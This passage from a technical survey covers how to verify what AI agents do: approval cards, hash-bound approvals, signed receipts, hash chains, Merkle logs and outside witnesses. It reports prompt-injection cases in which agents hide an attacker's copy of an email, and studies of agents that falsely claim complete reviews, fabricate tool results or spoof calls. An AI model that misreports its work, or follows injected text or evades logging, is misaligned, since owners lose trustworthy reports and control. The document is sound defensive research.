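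The agent often writes the description that the approver sees. In one of Kodathala and colleagues' tests, the agent emails a report to the user's boss with a blind copy to an attacker, and its description omits the copy. They compared this description with a card that trusted software generates from the canonical call. The card lists both recipients and puts the agent's explanation in a box marked as untrusted. All fifteen language models acting as approvers allowed the email when shown the agent's description and refused it when shown the card. Across the wider set of attacks, the models caught 30% with the agent's descriptions and 98% with the card. No people took part, so the test shows that the card contains the necessary information but doesn't show whether a busy person would notice it.

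A user can see the exact command and still not know what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that uninformative approval prompts contributed to 31. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. A prompt based on CXI's exact-effect check could show which files would change, at least for actions whose effects trusted code can work out in advance.

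### Whether the approved action is the one that runs

Payment law already ties approval to the details of the payment. Under Article 5 of *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, the payer must see the amount and the payee, the authentication code must be specific to both, and changing either invalidates the code.

Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway that extends this idea to every argument of a tool call. The gateway stores the call in canonical form and computes its hash. It then shows the trusted card on the user's phone, and the phone signs a value containing the hash and a single-use number. When the agent asks to proceed, the gateway runs its stored copy and marks the approval as used. If the agent submits different arguments, the hashes don't match and nothing runs. The phone's signing hardware doesn't display what it signs, so the user still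 has to trust the page that shows the card.

Common agent software often lacks this link. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten runtimes and could test eight of them for it. Three passed, one passed partly and four failed. LangGraph and Agno, for example, pause for approval and then execute whatever arguments are in the stored state when the run resumes, so anyone who can change that state can change the action after it has been approved. The OpenAI Agents SDK rejects altered arguments, but it was one of five runtimes in which someone could restore an earlier state and use the same approval twice. Developers can close several of these gaps, but a pause for approval doesn't close them by default.

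A browser agent faces the same problem, because code on a web page can replace the recipient just after the user clicks "Approve". *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) records the approved recipient and amount, compares them with the request as it leaves the browser, and stops the request if they differ.

AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol, has users approve mandates on a trusted interface. Kodathala and colleagues found that AP2's reference code rejected every attempt to alter what a mandate covered. But the protocol's sample approval card displayed a name the merchant had chosen, while the mandate was tied to the merchant's identifier, so two different payees could look the same to the user.

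### Approval fatigue

People also stop reading the prompts they are asked to approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, but users seem to examine a plan more carefully than yet another command.

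Anthropic then tested this. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful. An automatic classifier that reviews each action blocked 89% of the same commands.

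Anthropic has since made that classifier the default for many users. The company was evaluating its own product, and the classifier is not a deterministic gate. When Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, planted attacks in real coding sessions, the classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

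Users often avoid the prompts by giving permission in advance. In June 2026, 43% of active users of the command-line version had a rule that let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same as allowing every command. Automatic approval also contributed to 80 of the 290 file incidents. A safer way to reduce prompts is to run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and ask only about actions that reach outside it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that this cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. But the sandbox has to be set up correctly, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it as high-maintenance because each new capability needs its own configuration.

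A compromised agent can exploit a human approver's fatigue by flooding them with requests. None of the seven runtimes that Kodathala and colleagues could test limited the number of approval requests in a run. Their own gateway does limit them, but flooding still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time against a simulated human approver.

### Harm that builds up over several steps

A person can read an approval prompt carefully, approve exactly the action that runs, and still permit something they had forbidden. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. An injected instruction leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and several steps later the agent asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look right. A manifest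 for the last call would bind the approval to that exact file, but the approver also needs to know how the agent made the file.

Hossain and colleagues tested what helps by giving 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them harmful. The volunteers used one of four screens:

| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
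| With exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| With the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Volunteers clearly approved fewer harmful requests when they saw more information. The benefit of stating the consequence, for example that the attachment contains raw invoice rows, is less certain. After adjustment, stating the consequence was 7.9 percentage points better than showing the full log, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When the violation depended on a chain of several files, volunteers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each screen.

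Even the best screen let through almost a quarter of harmful requests, even though the researchers had prepared correct statements for the volunteers to read. In use, software has to work out the consequence first. Hossain and colleagues' monitor does this by recording the ancestry of every file the agent creates, and it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When the monitor blocked calls itself, including those for which its evidence was incomplete, the share of harmful effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

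## Signed receipts for calls that have run

After a call has passed the gate and run, the owner usually learns about it from the agent's own report, which can be wrong even if nobody has attacked the agent. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) cites two documented cases. OpenAI's o3 made false claims about its own actions, which OpenAI blamed on training graders that had rewarded attempts for looking successful. The research organisation METR found clear evidence of spoofed tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts from the evaluations during which OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face's infrastructure.

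### How often agents misreport their actions

Smyth and colleagues gave 12 models five file-review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service, and compared each final report with the recorded tool calls. They counted a file as read if a single line unique to that file reached the agent. Even by this standard, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of these runs, the report was misleading because it either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. The tasks were deliberately demanding, so the rates may be lower in ordinary work.

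An agent can also run the right call and misstate the result. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, now an old model, with tools that never returned a usable value. For example, a request for an account balance might return "#Zx!!". In 14.1% of responses, the model presented a value anyway without any warning or gave a false reason for withholding it. This never happened when the tool reported an error, but happened 45.3% of the time when the tool reported success and returned a redacted value. Requiring the model to write "OK" or "FAILED" before answering cut the overall rate to 0.87%.

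Sometimes a tool call never runs because of a fault in the runtime. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) examined 33,583 runs by 13 older models. Depending on the model, agents reported tool results without running any tool in 0% to 42.5% of runs. This happened largely because, when a model wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same output, the runtime accepted the answer and never executed the call.

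Better prompts and runtimes would prevent many of these errors, but the owner would still need evidence that a particular report is true. Smyth and colleagues had complete transcripts because they ran the agents themselves. An owner whose agent runs on someone else's servers can't count on having them. A receipt can provide the evidence. It is a signed record of one call, with fingerprints of the call's input and output.

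### A receipt for the email to Ana Ruiz

Suppose the agent has emailed the summary to Ana and the mail server has replied with a message number. The receipt below combines fields from several designs.

| Field | Value in the example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Call identifier | A unique number | Matches the receipt to the model's request and exposes duplicates |
| Signer | Identifier of the signing key | Tells a verifier which public key to use |
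| Caller | Hash of the agent's access token | Links the call to the authority it used |
| Tool | send_email | Names the function that ran |
| Input fingerprint | Hash of the recipient and body in canonical form | Exposes any later change to the arguments |
| Output fingerprint | Hash of the mail server's reply | Exposes any later change to the result |
| Outcome | Executed: yes. Succeeded: yes | Separates a refused call from one that failed partway |
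| Time | 16:04:31 | Places the call in a sequence |

Writing *x* for the arguments, *y* for the reply and *K* for the signer's private key, the record and its signature are

*r* = (identifier, signer, caller, tool, *H*(canon(*x*)), *H*(*y*), outcome, time)

*σ* = Sign(*K*, canon(*r*)).

The fingerprints keep the receipt small and the message private, but an investigator who has only the receipt can't read Ana's address from it. They need a copy of the arguments from somewhere else, and can use the fingerprint to check whether that copy is genuine.

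The outcome needs to record both whether the tool ran and whether it succeeded, because a failed call may still have had an effect. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) records the two separately. If the mail server rejects a malformed address, the tool never ran, but if the server crashes halfway through, the receipt marks the call as executed but unsuccessful, since the email may already have gone out.

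The value of a receipt depends heavily on who signs it. If the signer is honest and its key is safe, the receipt is good evidence that the signer observed the call. It doesn't prove that anyone permitted or wanted the call, or that the mail server's response was true. The injected email would produce an equally valid receipt, with the attacker's address in the hashed input. Sahu (2026) warns in *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* that even the time is only a reading of the signer's clock.

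### Receipts signed by the runtime

The runtime is the easiest place to create receipts because it already executes every call. Basu's NabaOS, published in March 2026, uses them to check what the model tells the user:

1. The runtime executes the call and signs a receipt. Besides hashes of the input and output, the receipt contains the number of results and some extracted facts, such as the senders of the emails it found.
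2. The model receives the tool's output and the receipt's identifier, but not the signing key.
3. The model writes its answer and labels the source of each claim. The labels come from Nyāya, a school of Indian philosophy, and separate direct observation from inference, outside testimony and reports that nothing exists.
4. Ordinary software compares each claim with the receipt it cites. If the model states that Alice sent five emails and the receipt records three, the user sees a warning.

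Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 scenarios in four languages, with errors inserted into 1,200 of them. It detected 94.2% of fabricated tool calls, 87.6% of wrong counts and 91.3% of false reports that a search had found nothing. It raised false alarms on 4% of the correct responses and added less than 15 milliseconds to each response, far less than a zero-knowledge proof would add. Looking up a receipt is a deterministic check, so the missed fabrications probably come from the step that extracts claims from the answer.

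These figures may not carry over to real errors, which can be subtler than a changed number. NabaOS also assumes the model will supply accurate labels. Between 85% and 92% of responses included the required labels, depending on the model, and the system treats the rest as unsupported. A model that labelled its guesses as tool output could get some of them past the system. Detection of fabricated calls and wrong counts doesn't depend on the labels, so it should be less affected.

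The receipt itself has a gap. Basu explains that changing the result count would invalidate the signature, but the printed formula is

*σ* = MAC(*K*, identifier ‖ tool ‖ *H*(input) ‖ *H*(output) ‖ time),

which covers neither the count nor the extracted facts. Anyone who can edit a stored receipt could change the count from three to five, and the signature would still verify. A verifier who kept the full output could detect the change by counting again. Including both fields in the formula would be a simpler solution.

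A more basic limitation is that NabaOS signs receipts with a keyed hash, so anyone who can check a receipt can also forge one. The receipts can still catch a model that invents a call, because the model never sees the key, but they can't settle a dispute between the owner and the operator. Public-key signatures would let someone check a receipt without being able to forge one, but an operator who controls the runtime could still sign a false record.

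### Receipts signed by a proxy

A proxy is a separate program that passes messages between the agent and its tool servers. If the proxy holds the signing key, an attacker who takes over the agent's process can't use it to forge receipts. Maxwell's Epistemic Guard, released in November 2026, works this way. Before it starts each tool server, it removes the signing keys from the settings the server would inherit. It then signs a receipt for every call that passes through. In a test of 40 calls that included tool errors, rejected arguments and crashes, it classified every outcome correctly and leaked no key.

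This protection depends on the operator's setup. If the key is in a file, the proxy has to run under its own user account, or other programs could read the key. The agent must also have no way around the proxy, such as a shell command that sends email directly. Epistemic Guard currently covers only servers that communicate through standard input and output, so a remote server needs a local bridge.

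Epistemic Guard also controls what enters the agent's long-term memory. It sorts information into seven categories, including user statements, verified tool results, inferences, the model's own narration and untrusted text from tools. The memory store accepts only signed entries, and every category except narration and untrusted text has its own signing key. If the model writes "I emailed the summary to Ana" when no email went out, it can't save that sentence as a verified result for a later session to rely on.

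In Maxwell's tests, the store blocked all 100 unauthorised entries, of which half were narration and half used forged keys. But all five keys come from a single secret seed, so anyone who stole it could sign entries for any of those sources.

A proxy keeps the receipts out of the agent's control, but the operator usually runs both the proxy and the agent. An owner who distrusts the operator therefore gains little from the proxy.

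### Receipts signed by both sides

William Hou maintains Signet, a project for MCP that began with receipts signed only by the agent. According to an early description of Signet, such a receipt proves only that the agent's key signed an intention to call a tool, not that the server received the call or that the named owner controls the key.

Later versions let the server sign its response with its own key. Having signatures from both the agent and the server helps settle disputes. Suppose an email goes to the wrong address, and the agent's operator and the mail provider blame each other. If the provider can produce the agent's signed request with that address in it, the error arose on the agent's side. If the signed request has the correct address, the provider has to explain why the email went elsewhere. With only the server's signature, a dishonest provider could claim that the agent had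 asked for the wrong address.

This works only if the keys belong to different parties. According to Signet's documentation, the server co-signs responses "when you control both sides", and when Signet runs as a proxy, it adds the second signature locally. In either case, one organisation may hold both keys and could create a matching pair of false records.

### Receipts signed by the receiving service

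Figuera (2026) argues in *Notarized Agents* that the party recording an action should be independent of the party performing it. The service that receives the call is well placed to record it, since it observes the request directly and the operator doesn't control the service's signing key. One model for the idea is Apple's Find My network, in which passing iPhones report a lost tag's location in a form that only the tag's owner can decrypt.

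Figuera's protocol, Sello, solves a practical problem with this arrangement. The mail server has no relationship with the agent's owner, so it needs to learn which encryption key to use, and it can't safely take the agent's word for it. Sello puts the owner's public key inside the access token. For the email to Ana, it works as follows:

1. The token issuer signs a token that contains the owner's public encryption key and a list of acceptable transparency logs, which are append-only public records.
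2. The agent presents the token with its call. The mail server verifies the issuer's signature and extracts the owner's key. The agent can't substitute another key without invalidating the token.
3. The mail server sends the email, or refuses to.
4. The server writes the body of the receipt, with an agent identifier derived from the token, the type of action, hashes of the input and output, the outcome and the time.
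5. It encrypts the body with the owner's key, then signs the result with its own private key. The part it leaves unencrypted includes a hash of the token.
6. It submits the receipt to one of the listed logs, which returns a proof that the receipt is included.
7. Later, the owner computes the hash of the token and searches the logs for it. For each match, the owner checks the log's proof, looks up the mail server's public key in a registry, verifies the signature and decrypts the body.

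With *pk*ₒ for the owner's public key and *sk*ₛ for the service's private key, the receipt is

Sign(*sk*ₛ, Encrypt(*pk*ₒ, body)).

The operator never holds the mail server's signing key, so it can't forge or rewrite a receipt. If the runtime's log shows an email to Ana but the hash in the receipt doesn't match the logged arguments, the owner knows one of the records is wrong. The standard fields don't show the address the server used. A service could add it, because the format allows extra fields and only the owner can read them.

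A receipt takes up 467 bytes however long the email is. On a laptop, the median time was about 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt and 0.28 milliseconds to verify one. These measurements used a simulated log in the same program, so they exclude the time needed to reach a real log. That time need not delay the agent, because the service can answer first and submit the receipt afterwards.

Sello moves the owner's trust to the registry of service keys and the token issuer. If the operator also issued the tokens, it could insert its own encryption key, and the owner couldn't read the receipts. An owner who loses the decryption key loses access to every past receipt. The public part of a receipt reveals which service signed it, and anyone with the token can find all its receipts, though not read them. A service that colludes with the operator can sign a false record. Figuera notes that an action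 involving several independent services is harder to fake, because all of them would have to sign consistent receipts.

The largest obstacle is that services have little reason to take part. Figuera reports that Sello had no adopters when the paper appeared in May 2026. A regulator could require receipts, for example under the logging rules of the EU's AI Act, or a payment system could refuse to settle transactions without them. Until something like that happens, an owner who wants receipts mostly has to rely on the operator's own software.

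Figuera compares Sello with seven other systems and concludes that none of the others has the receiving service do the signing. This seems unfair to Signet, since Figuera also says that Signet's servers sign responses with their own keys. Signet does lack Sello's public log and its encryption to a separate owner's key.

### Connecting a statement to the steps behind it

A receipt for a call doesn't by itself show which sentence in the agent's answer depends on that call. Suppose the agent tells the user that a web page gives 3 May as a deadline. The answer may cite a real passage, and the log may accurately record a real run, but the passage could come from an older version of the page, or the log from a different run. Checking the citation and the log separately would not reveal either mismatch.

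Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, published in October, tie these pieces together. Their receipt locates the statement in the agent's output by event number, field, and first and last character. It also identifies the exact passage in the source, the version of the source, and all the steps up to the answer. A single hash then covers everything:

*D* = *H*(*D*ₑ ‖ *h* ‖ *a* ‖ *H*(*R*) ‖ *H*(*m*)),

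where *D*ₑ is the hash of the ordered steps, *h* the hash of the statement, *a* its location, *R* the list of source passages and *m* a description of the run and its sources. (A fixed label that identifies the format also goes into the hash.) To check the claim about the deadline, a verifier cuts the stated characters out of the stored answer, looks up the passage and recomputes *D*. If someone attaches the receipt to another statement or another run, the check fails.

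The full check detected 1,275 of 1,280 test swaps in which a component was replaced with one from elsewhere. When a statement had moved from one record to another, a citation and a separate log caught 18.0% of cases, or 22.7% if both had the same run number, while the combined receipt caught 99.2%. Checking a receipt took about half a millisecond during the run.

A statement can be correctly linked to a source that doesn't support it, so Hu and colleagues test for support separately. A simple test based on shared words accepted all 16 false claims that they had worded to pass it. On 384 pairs of claims and passages, that test accepted 32.3% of unsupported claims, while one that also checked for conflicts between claim and passage accepted 7.3%. The scheme also requires trust in the software that records the run. *D* is a hash, not a signature, so a dishonest recorder can invent a run and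 compute a matching value.

Epistemic Guard addresses the narrower question of whether the agent claims to have done something for which there is no receipt. A small language model finds sentences that report a completed action. Ordinary code then looks for a successful receipt with a matching action and target. If the agent writes that it emailed Ana, a receipt for an email to Ben isn't enough.

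On 250 prepared examples, the check caught 96.7% of unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 10.2% of acceptable replies. On 60 replies from live tool use, it caught 25 of 26 unsupported claims but flagged 13 of 34 acceptable replies. Seven of these false alarms were triggered by honest reports such as "attempted X, but failed", and the other six involved tools with unfamiliar names. Maxwell considers this acceptable because a false alarm causes one retry, while a missed fabrication may corrupt later work. But a retry could also teach an agent, or its developer, to omit honest reports of failure.

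### Competing IETF drafts

If every system uses its own format, an auditor needs separate software for each. Several people have therefore submitted receipt formats to the IETF. Sahu's draft refers to seven other drafts for recording agent actions. The table compares Sahu's format with those in *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) and *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026).

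| | Farley | Sahu | xkumakichi |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the receipt mainly records | A policy decision, such as "allow" or "deny" | An attempted action and whether it succeeded | A call, who delegated it, whether it succeeded and how long it took |
| Who signs | Typically a proxy between the agent and the server | The enforcement point beside the agent | One party, with an optional second signature from the caller |
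| Tool arguments | Raw arguments forbidden; a hash is optional | A required field for details, preferably hashes or identifiers | Identified without revealing their contents |

Farley's and Sahu's drafts both use JSON records and Ed25519 signatures, and anyone with the right public key can check a receipt offline. Both require the verifier to obtain or confirm that key through a separate channel. Otherwise a forger could sign a false receipt with a new key and include the matching public key in it. Sahu requires each receipt to contain a hash of the previous one, while Farley makes this optional.

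What a receipt records matters more than these details. In Farley's format, a decision receipt has to name the tool and the decision, but it need not identify the arguments. Minimal receipts for the injected email and the email to Ana would both contain "send_email" and "allow". To tell the two apart, an issuer has to include the optional hash. A decision to allow a call also doesn't show that the call ran, so an auditor needs a later receipt for the outcome.

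Farley's format is stronger on policy. A receipt can include a hash of the rules in force, and the draft specifies how to compute it from the published policy files. An outsider can then confirm which rules the signer claims to have applied, but not that the signer applied them correctly. An optional mode lets the issuer reveal one field of a receipt while hiding the rest. This mode adds at least 16 random bytes to each field before hashing. Without them, anyone with a staff directory could identify a hidden address by hashing every address in the directory and finding the match.

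None of these documents is a standard. Individuals can submit drafts to the IETF without endorsement, and a draft expires after six months unless its author replaces it. The IETF's page for xkumakichi's draft lists no responsible area director, the official who would oversee its progress towards publication. The three drafts in the table expire between January and March 2027.

The formats are also incompatible in ways a reader might not notice. Farley sorts all the fields alphabetically before signing, while Sahu keeps the outer fields in a fixed order and sorts only the details of the action, so a signature made under one set of rules fails under the other. Software can translate the contents, and Epistemic Guard handled all 58 official test cases for importing receipts from AER-1, another IETF draft. When it exports a receipt to AER-1, however, Epistemic Guard's own signature stays in the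 original log, so an auditor needs the original record to verify it.

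## Logs that reveal alteration and omission

An operator who can't alter a signed receipt can still delete it. If the agent sends one email to Ana Ruiz and another to an attacker, the operator could hand over only the receipt for Ana's email, and its signature would verify. To notice the missing receipt, the owner needs a log that exposes deletions as well as edits.

### A hash chain over four calls

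Suppose the agent makes four calls:

1. It fetches the web page.
2. It emails the summary to Ana.
3. It emails the summary to the attacker.
4. It reads the user's calendar.

A hash chain ties each entry to the one before it. With *r*ᵢ for the record of call *i* and *h*₀ for a fixed starting value, the log stores each record together with

*h*ᵢ = *H*(canon(*r*ᵢ) ‖ *h*ᵢ₋₁).

If the operator changes the recipient in *r*₃ to Ana's address, an auditor who recomputes *h*₃ gets a different value from the stored one. If the operator replaces *h*₃ too, the stored *h*₄ no longer matches, because it depends on *h*₃.

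However, an operator who holds the whole chain can delete *r*₃, compute

*h*₄′ = *H*(canon(*r*₄) ‖ *h*₂)

and store it in place of *h*₄. The log now has three entries, every link is correct, and nothing indicates that a fourth ever existed. Signatures don't prevent this if the operator holds the signing key. *aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorisation system for agents, also numbers its entries, but anyone who can rewrite the whole table can renumber them. Deleting the last entry is easier still, because no later hash needs repair.

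A chain also can't correct a record that was false from the start. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, added a hash chain to the log of the coding agent aider and made the agent's runtime falsify the log as it ran. In 14 runs the runtime left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. The chain verified in all 28 runs. Dai and colleagues also audited 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the runtime.

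### An outside witness

The simplest remedy is a witness, a party outside the operator's control that periodically stores the number of entries and the latest hash. After the four calls, the witness holds 4 and *h*₄. If the operator then deletes the entry for the email to the attacker and rebuilds the chain, neither value matches the log. If the log has grown in the meantime, the auditor compares the hash at entry 4 with *h*₄.

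With halo-record, a small Python package, a developer wraps an agent in one line of code, and each action is recorded as a line in a hash-chained file. A witness receives only the line count and the latest hash. In the package's demonstration, the user deletes a line from a fictional company's log, and the resulting report flags the deletion. If the deleted line is in the middle of the file, the broken link is enough to expose the deletion. The witness is needed to detect the change if someone also recomputes the chain or removes the last line.

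The witness protects only entries that existed when it last stored a hash. If it stores one hourly, the operator has up to an hour to remove an entry unnoticed. Comparing the log with the witness also can't reveal whether the operator failed to log the email in the first place, so the package's documentation overstates the comparison by calling it a check of completeness.

Brian Kuan, who wrote the package, has a commercial interest in witnesses because he plans to fund the work by hosting a witness service, according to Help Net Security's *Halo-record* (August 2026). The argument for an outside witness still holds, since a customer has no reason to trust a witness that the vendor runs, and the open protocol lets anyone else offer the service. Kuan described early adopters as mostly engineers and security researchers trying it out.

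### Merkle trees and their proofs

To check one entry against the latest hash of a chain, an auditor needs every later record as well. A Merkle tree makes this much cheaper by hashing entries in pairs. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, define one that gives the following for eight entries *d*₁ to *d*₈:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(0 ‖ *d*ᵢ)

*h*₁₋₂ = *H*(1 ‖ *h*₁ ‖ *h*₂), and likewise *h*₃₋₄, *h*₅₋₆ and *h*₇₋₈

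*h*₁₋₄ = *H*(1 ‖ *h*₁₋₂ ‖ *h*₃₋₄), and likewise *h*₅₋₈

*root*₈ = *H*(1 ‖ *h*₁₋₄ ‖ *h*₅₋₈).

The prefixes 0 and 1 stop anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry. The log signs the root.

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the tree. For entry 3, the log supplies *h*₄, *h*₁₋₂ and *h*₅₋₈. The owner hashes their own copy of the entry to get *h*₃, combines it with *h*₄ to get *h*₃₋₄, combines that with *h*₁₋₂ to get *h*₁₋₄, and combines that with *h*₅₋₈ to get a root hash. If this matches the signed root, the log contains the entry. The proof takes three hashes for a log of eight entries and about 20 for a log of a million.

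A consistency proof shows that the log has only added entries. Suppose an auditor kept the root from when the log had six entries, *root*₆ = *H*(1 ‖ *h*₁₋₄ ‖ *h*₅₋₆). The log supplies *h*₁₋₄, *h*₅₋₆ and *h*₇₋₈. The auditor rebuilds *root*₆ from *h*₁₋₄ and *h*₅₋₆, then checks that

*root*₈ = *H*(1 ‖ *h*₁₋₄ ‖ *H*(1 ‖ *h*₅₋₆ ‖ *h*₇₋₈)).

If both roots match, the first six entries are unchanged. Removing entry 3 undetected would require finding a different set of entries with the same hash, which nobody knows how to do.

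Maxwell's Epistemic Guard keeps its receipts in such a tree, and in a test it rejected all 200 altered receipts. As with a chain, an operator who controls the whole tree can still rebuild it without detection unless someone else holds an earlier root.

### Logs that several witnesses sign

A dishonest log operator could maintain two trees and show one to the owner and the other to an investigator. Each tree would pass its own consistency checks. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this problem, known as a split view, and conclude that users of Certificate Transparency have to trust each log.

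Newer designs reduce the need for that trust by using several witnesses. Each witness stores the last root it signed and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between the two. Clients reject any root without enough signatures. If there are *n* witnesses and a client requires *k* signatures, two conflicting roots can both get enough signatures only if at least 2*k* − *n* witnesses sign both. With five witnesses and three required signatures, one dishonest witness could be enough. If four signatures are required, at least three witnesses must be dishonest, but the log becomes unusable whenever two are offline.

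The calculation assumes that everyone relies on the same witnesses. According to a message on the mailing list of Sigsum, a transparency-log project, if the client and the person monitoring the log trust entirely different witnesses, the log can show each group a different tree. Witnesses also don't check whether an entry is true.

Certificate Transparency is the main precedent for public logs of this kind. It records the certificates that browsers use to identify websites, so a domain's owner can discover a certificate they never requested. Sigstore's Rekor does the same for signatures on software. Both depend on someone reading the log. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes work on a monitor that alerts maintainers when a new signature appears for their package. Such an alert could be the first sign that an attacker has taken over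 their release process.

Sigstore's *Rekor v2* builds witnessing into the log. But Sigstore has since decided to keep version 1 as the default on its public service for the foreseeable future, because version 2 would break existing client software.

### SCITT

The IETF's current framework for such logs is called Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (SCITT). Its architecture became a proposed standard in June 2026. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, divide the work as follows:

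1. An issuer signs a statement.
2. A transparency service verifies the signature and applies its registration policy, which it must also publish in the log.
3. The service adds the statement to the log and returns a receipt. In SCITT, "receipt" means the log's signed proof of inclusion, whereas elsewhere it means a record of a tool call.
4. Anyone relying on the statement checks the receipt, and auditors can replay the whole log.

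The architecture requires an append-only log that shows everyone the same sequence of entries, but it doesn't prescribe a data structure. Birkholz and colleagues wrote it for software supply chains, although a statement can contain anything. IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* lists related individual drafts on agents. One draft on the IETF site makes the agent's operator the issuer and puts an independent "evidence custodian" in charge of the log. The operator can't alter an entry after submitting it, but still decides what to submit.

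### Actions that nobody recorded

If the runtime emails the attacker without logging the call, no proof about the log's entries can reveal it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves this by comparing two possible histories. In both, the agent sent two authorised emails, but in the second it also sent an unauthorised email and left it out of the log. The log, its signatures and the witnesses' hashes are identical in both histories, so no sound rule can establish from these records alone that every email was authorised.

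An auditor can prove a violation with one email sent without permission, provided the record of permissions is complete. Proving that there was no violation is harder, because the auditor needs a record that must include every relevant action and that the audited party doesn't write.

In Zhao's worked example, a company's mail gateway shows four outgoing emails with attachments, while the agent's correctly signed log has three. The comparison does not show why the counts differ. The agent may have bypassed the log, the log may have lost an entry, or an employee may have used the same account. The gateway could settle this by also recording which program sent each email.

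Dai and colleagues tested a similar comparison on coding agents. A separate process recorded all traffic between the runtime and the model, along with every program started and file changed. On 84 runs with GPT-5.5, using rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms. It also found accidental omissions. The logs of SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, were missing tool calls in 19 of 28 runs because the agent rejected some of the model's replies, such as those with several calls at once, and logged neither the reply nor the rejection.

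The second record needed at least 1.08 times the storage of the logs it checked, and 2.78 times as implemented. It also requires either an honest operator or a copy held by someone else. The model provider can hold that copy, and its stored copies of all 708 model calls matched the second record exactly. But a provider has only what the runtime sends it. When Dai and colleagues made the runtime report to both the model and the log that a failed test had passed, the record of model traffic contained the same false result. The separate record of programs exposed it in all 11 cases.

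A system can also force every call through a single recording point. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) has to sign every call that uses a credential, and it records each time it signs or refuses. Each signed call carries the latest hash of the chain, so the tool servers receive evidence against which the log can later be checked. Editing a local file needs no credential, so the system relies solely on the runtime's report of such actions and labels those entries accordingly. Whenever the recording point fails, the agent loses access to every service that requires a credential.

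*HANSARD* (2026) places recorders at five points, including model calls, tool calls and messages between agents, and numbers the entries at each one so that a missing entry leaves a gap. The recorders keep their keys in protected hardware so that the agent can't renumber entries to hide a gap. But the numbers can't be used to check a channel that has no recorder.

Agent Authenticator also sends a heartbeat, a signed message at regular intervals, so an administrator can't switch it off unnoticed. Missing messages show when recording stopped, but not what the agent did while it was off or whether the cause was sabotage or a crash.

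Heartbeats help less with what Figuera calls the suppression attack, in which an agent uses only services that don't issue receipts, leaving a log as empty as an idle agent's. Figuera suggests having designated services send heartbeats during a session, but concedes that the operator could block them. A heartbeat from the mail server also wouldn't reveal a call to another service. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) explicitly excludes completeness from its goals and protects only the events that reach it.

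### Records that nobody published

A mail server may write a receipt for the attacker's email and never submit it to the log. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that issuers can submit statements selectively, and they advise rejecting any statement that lacks a receipt from a trusted service. That works for certificates and software, which a browser or user can refuse later, but not for an email that has already arrived.

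The check therefore has to happen before a tool call runs. The gate could publish a record of the approved call and release the email only after the log returns an inclusion proof. Every call would then wait for the log, and a log outage would stop the agent. Sello lets the service submit its receipt after the call, which avoids the delay but gives the service a chance to withhold the receipt.

Sequence numbers let the owner detect missing receipts with less overhead. If the owner finds receipts 1, 2 and 4 for a token, receipt 3 is missing. Withholding the final receipt leaves no gap, so the service would also have to publish its latest number at regular intervals. Those messages would reveal how many calls the agent makes, and a dishonest service could still reuse a number or never create a receipt for a call.

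### Entries missing from an answer

Even when the log contains every receipt, the owner may not receive them all. If 20 receipts match a query and the log returns only 10, each of those 10 will have a valid inclusion proof, so the owner can't tell from the proofs that any are missing. Figuera lists three causes: the log operator withholds entries, the search index is incomplete, or the owner queries the wrong log. Rekor's index, for example, may not support searches by token hash, which Sello uses to find receipts.

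| Countermeasure | What it achieves | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The log signs a statement that its answer contains every match up to a given size | A false answer becomes evidence against the log | Someone still has to find a missing entry to expose the lie |
| The owner downloads and searches the whole log | The log operator can't hide an entry by filtering the results | A billion Sello receipts would take up about 467 gigabytes |
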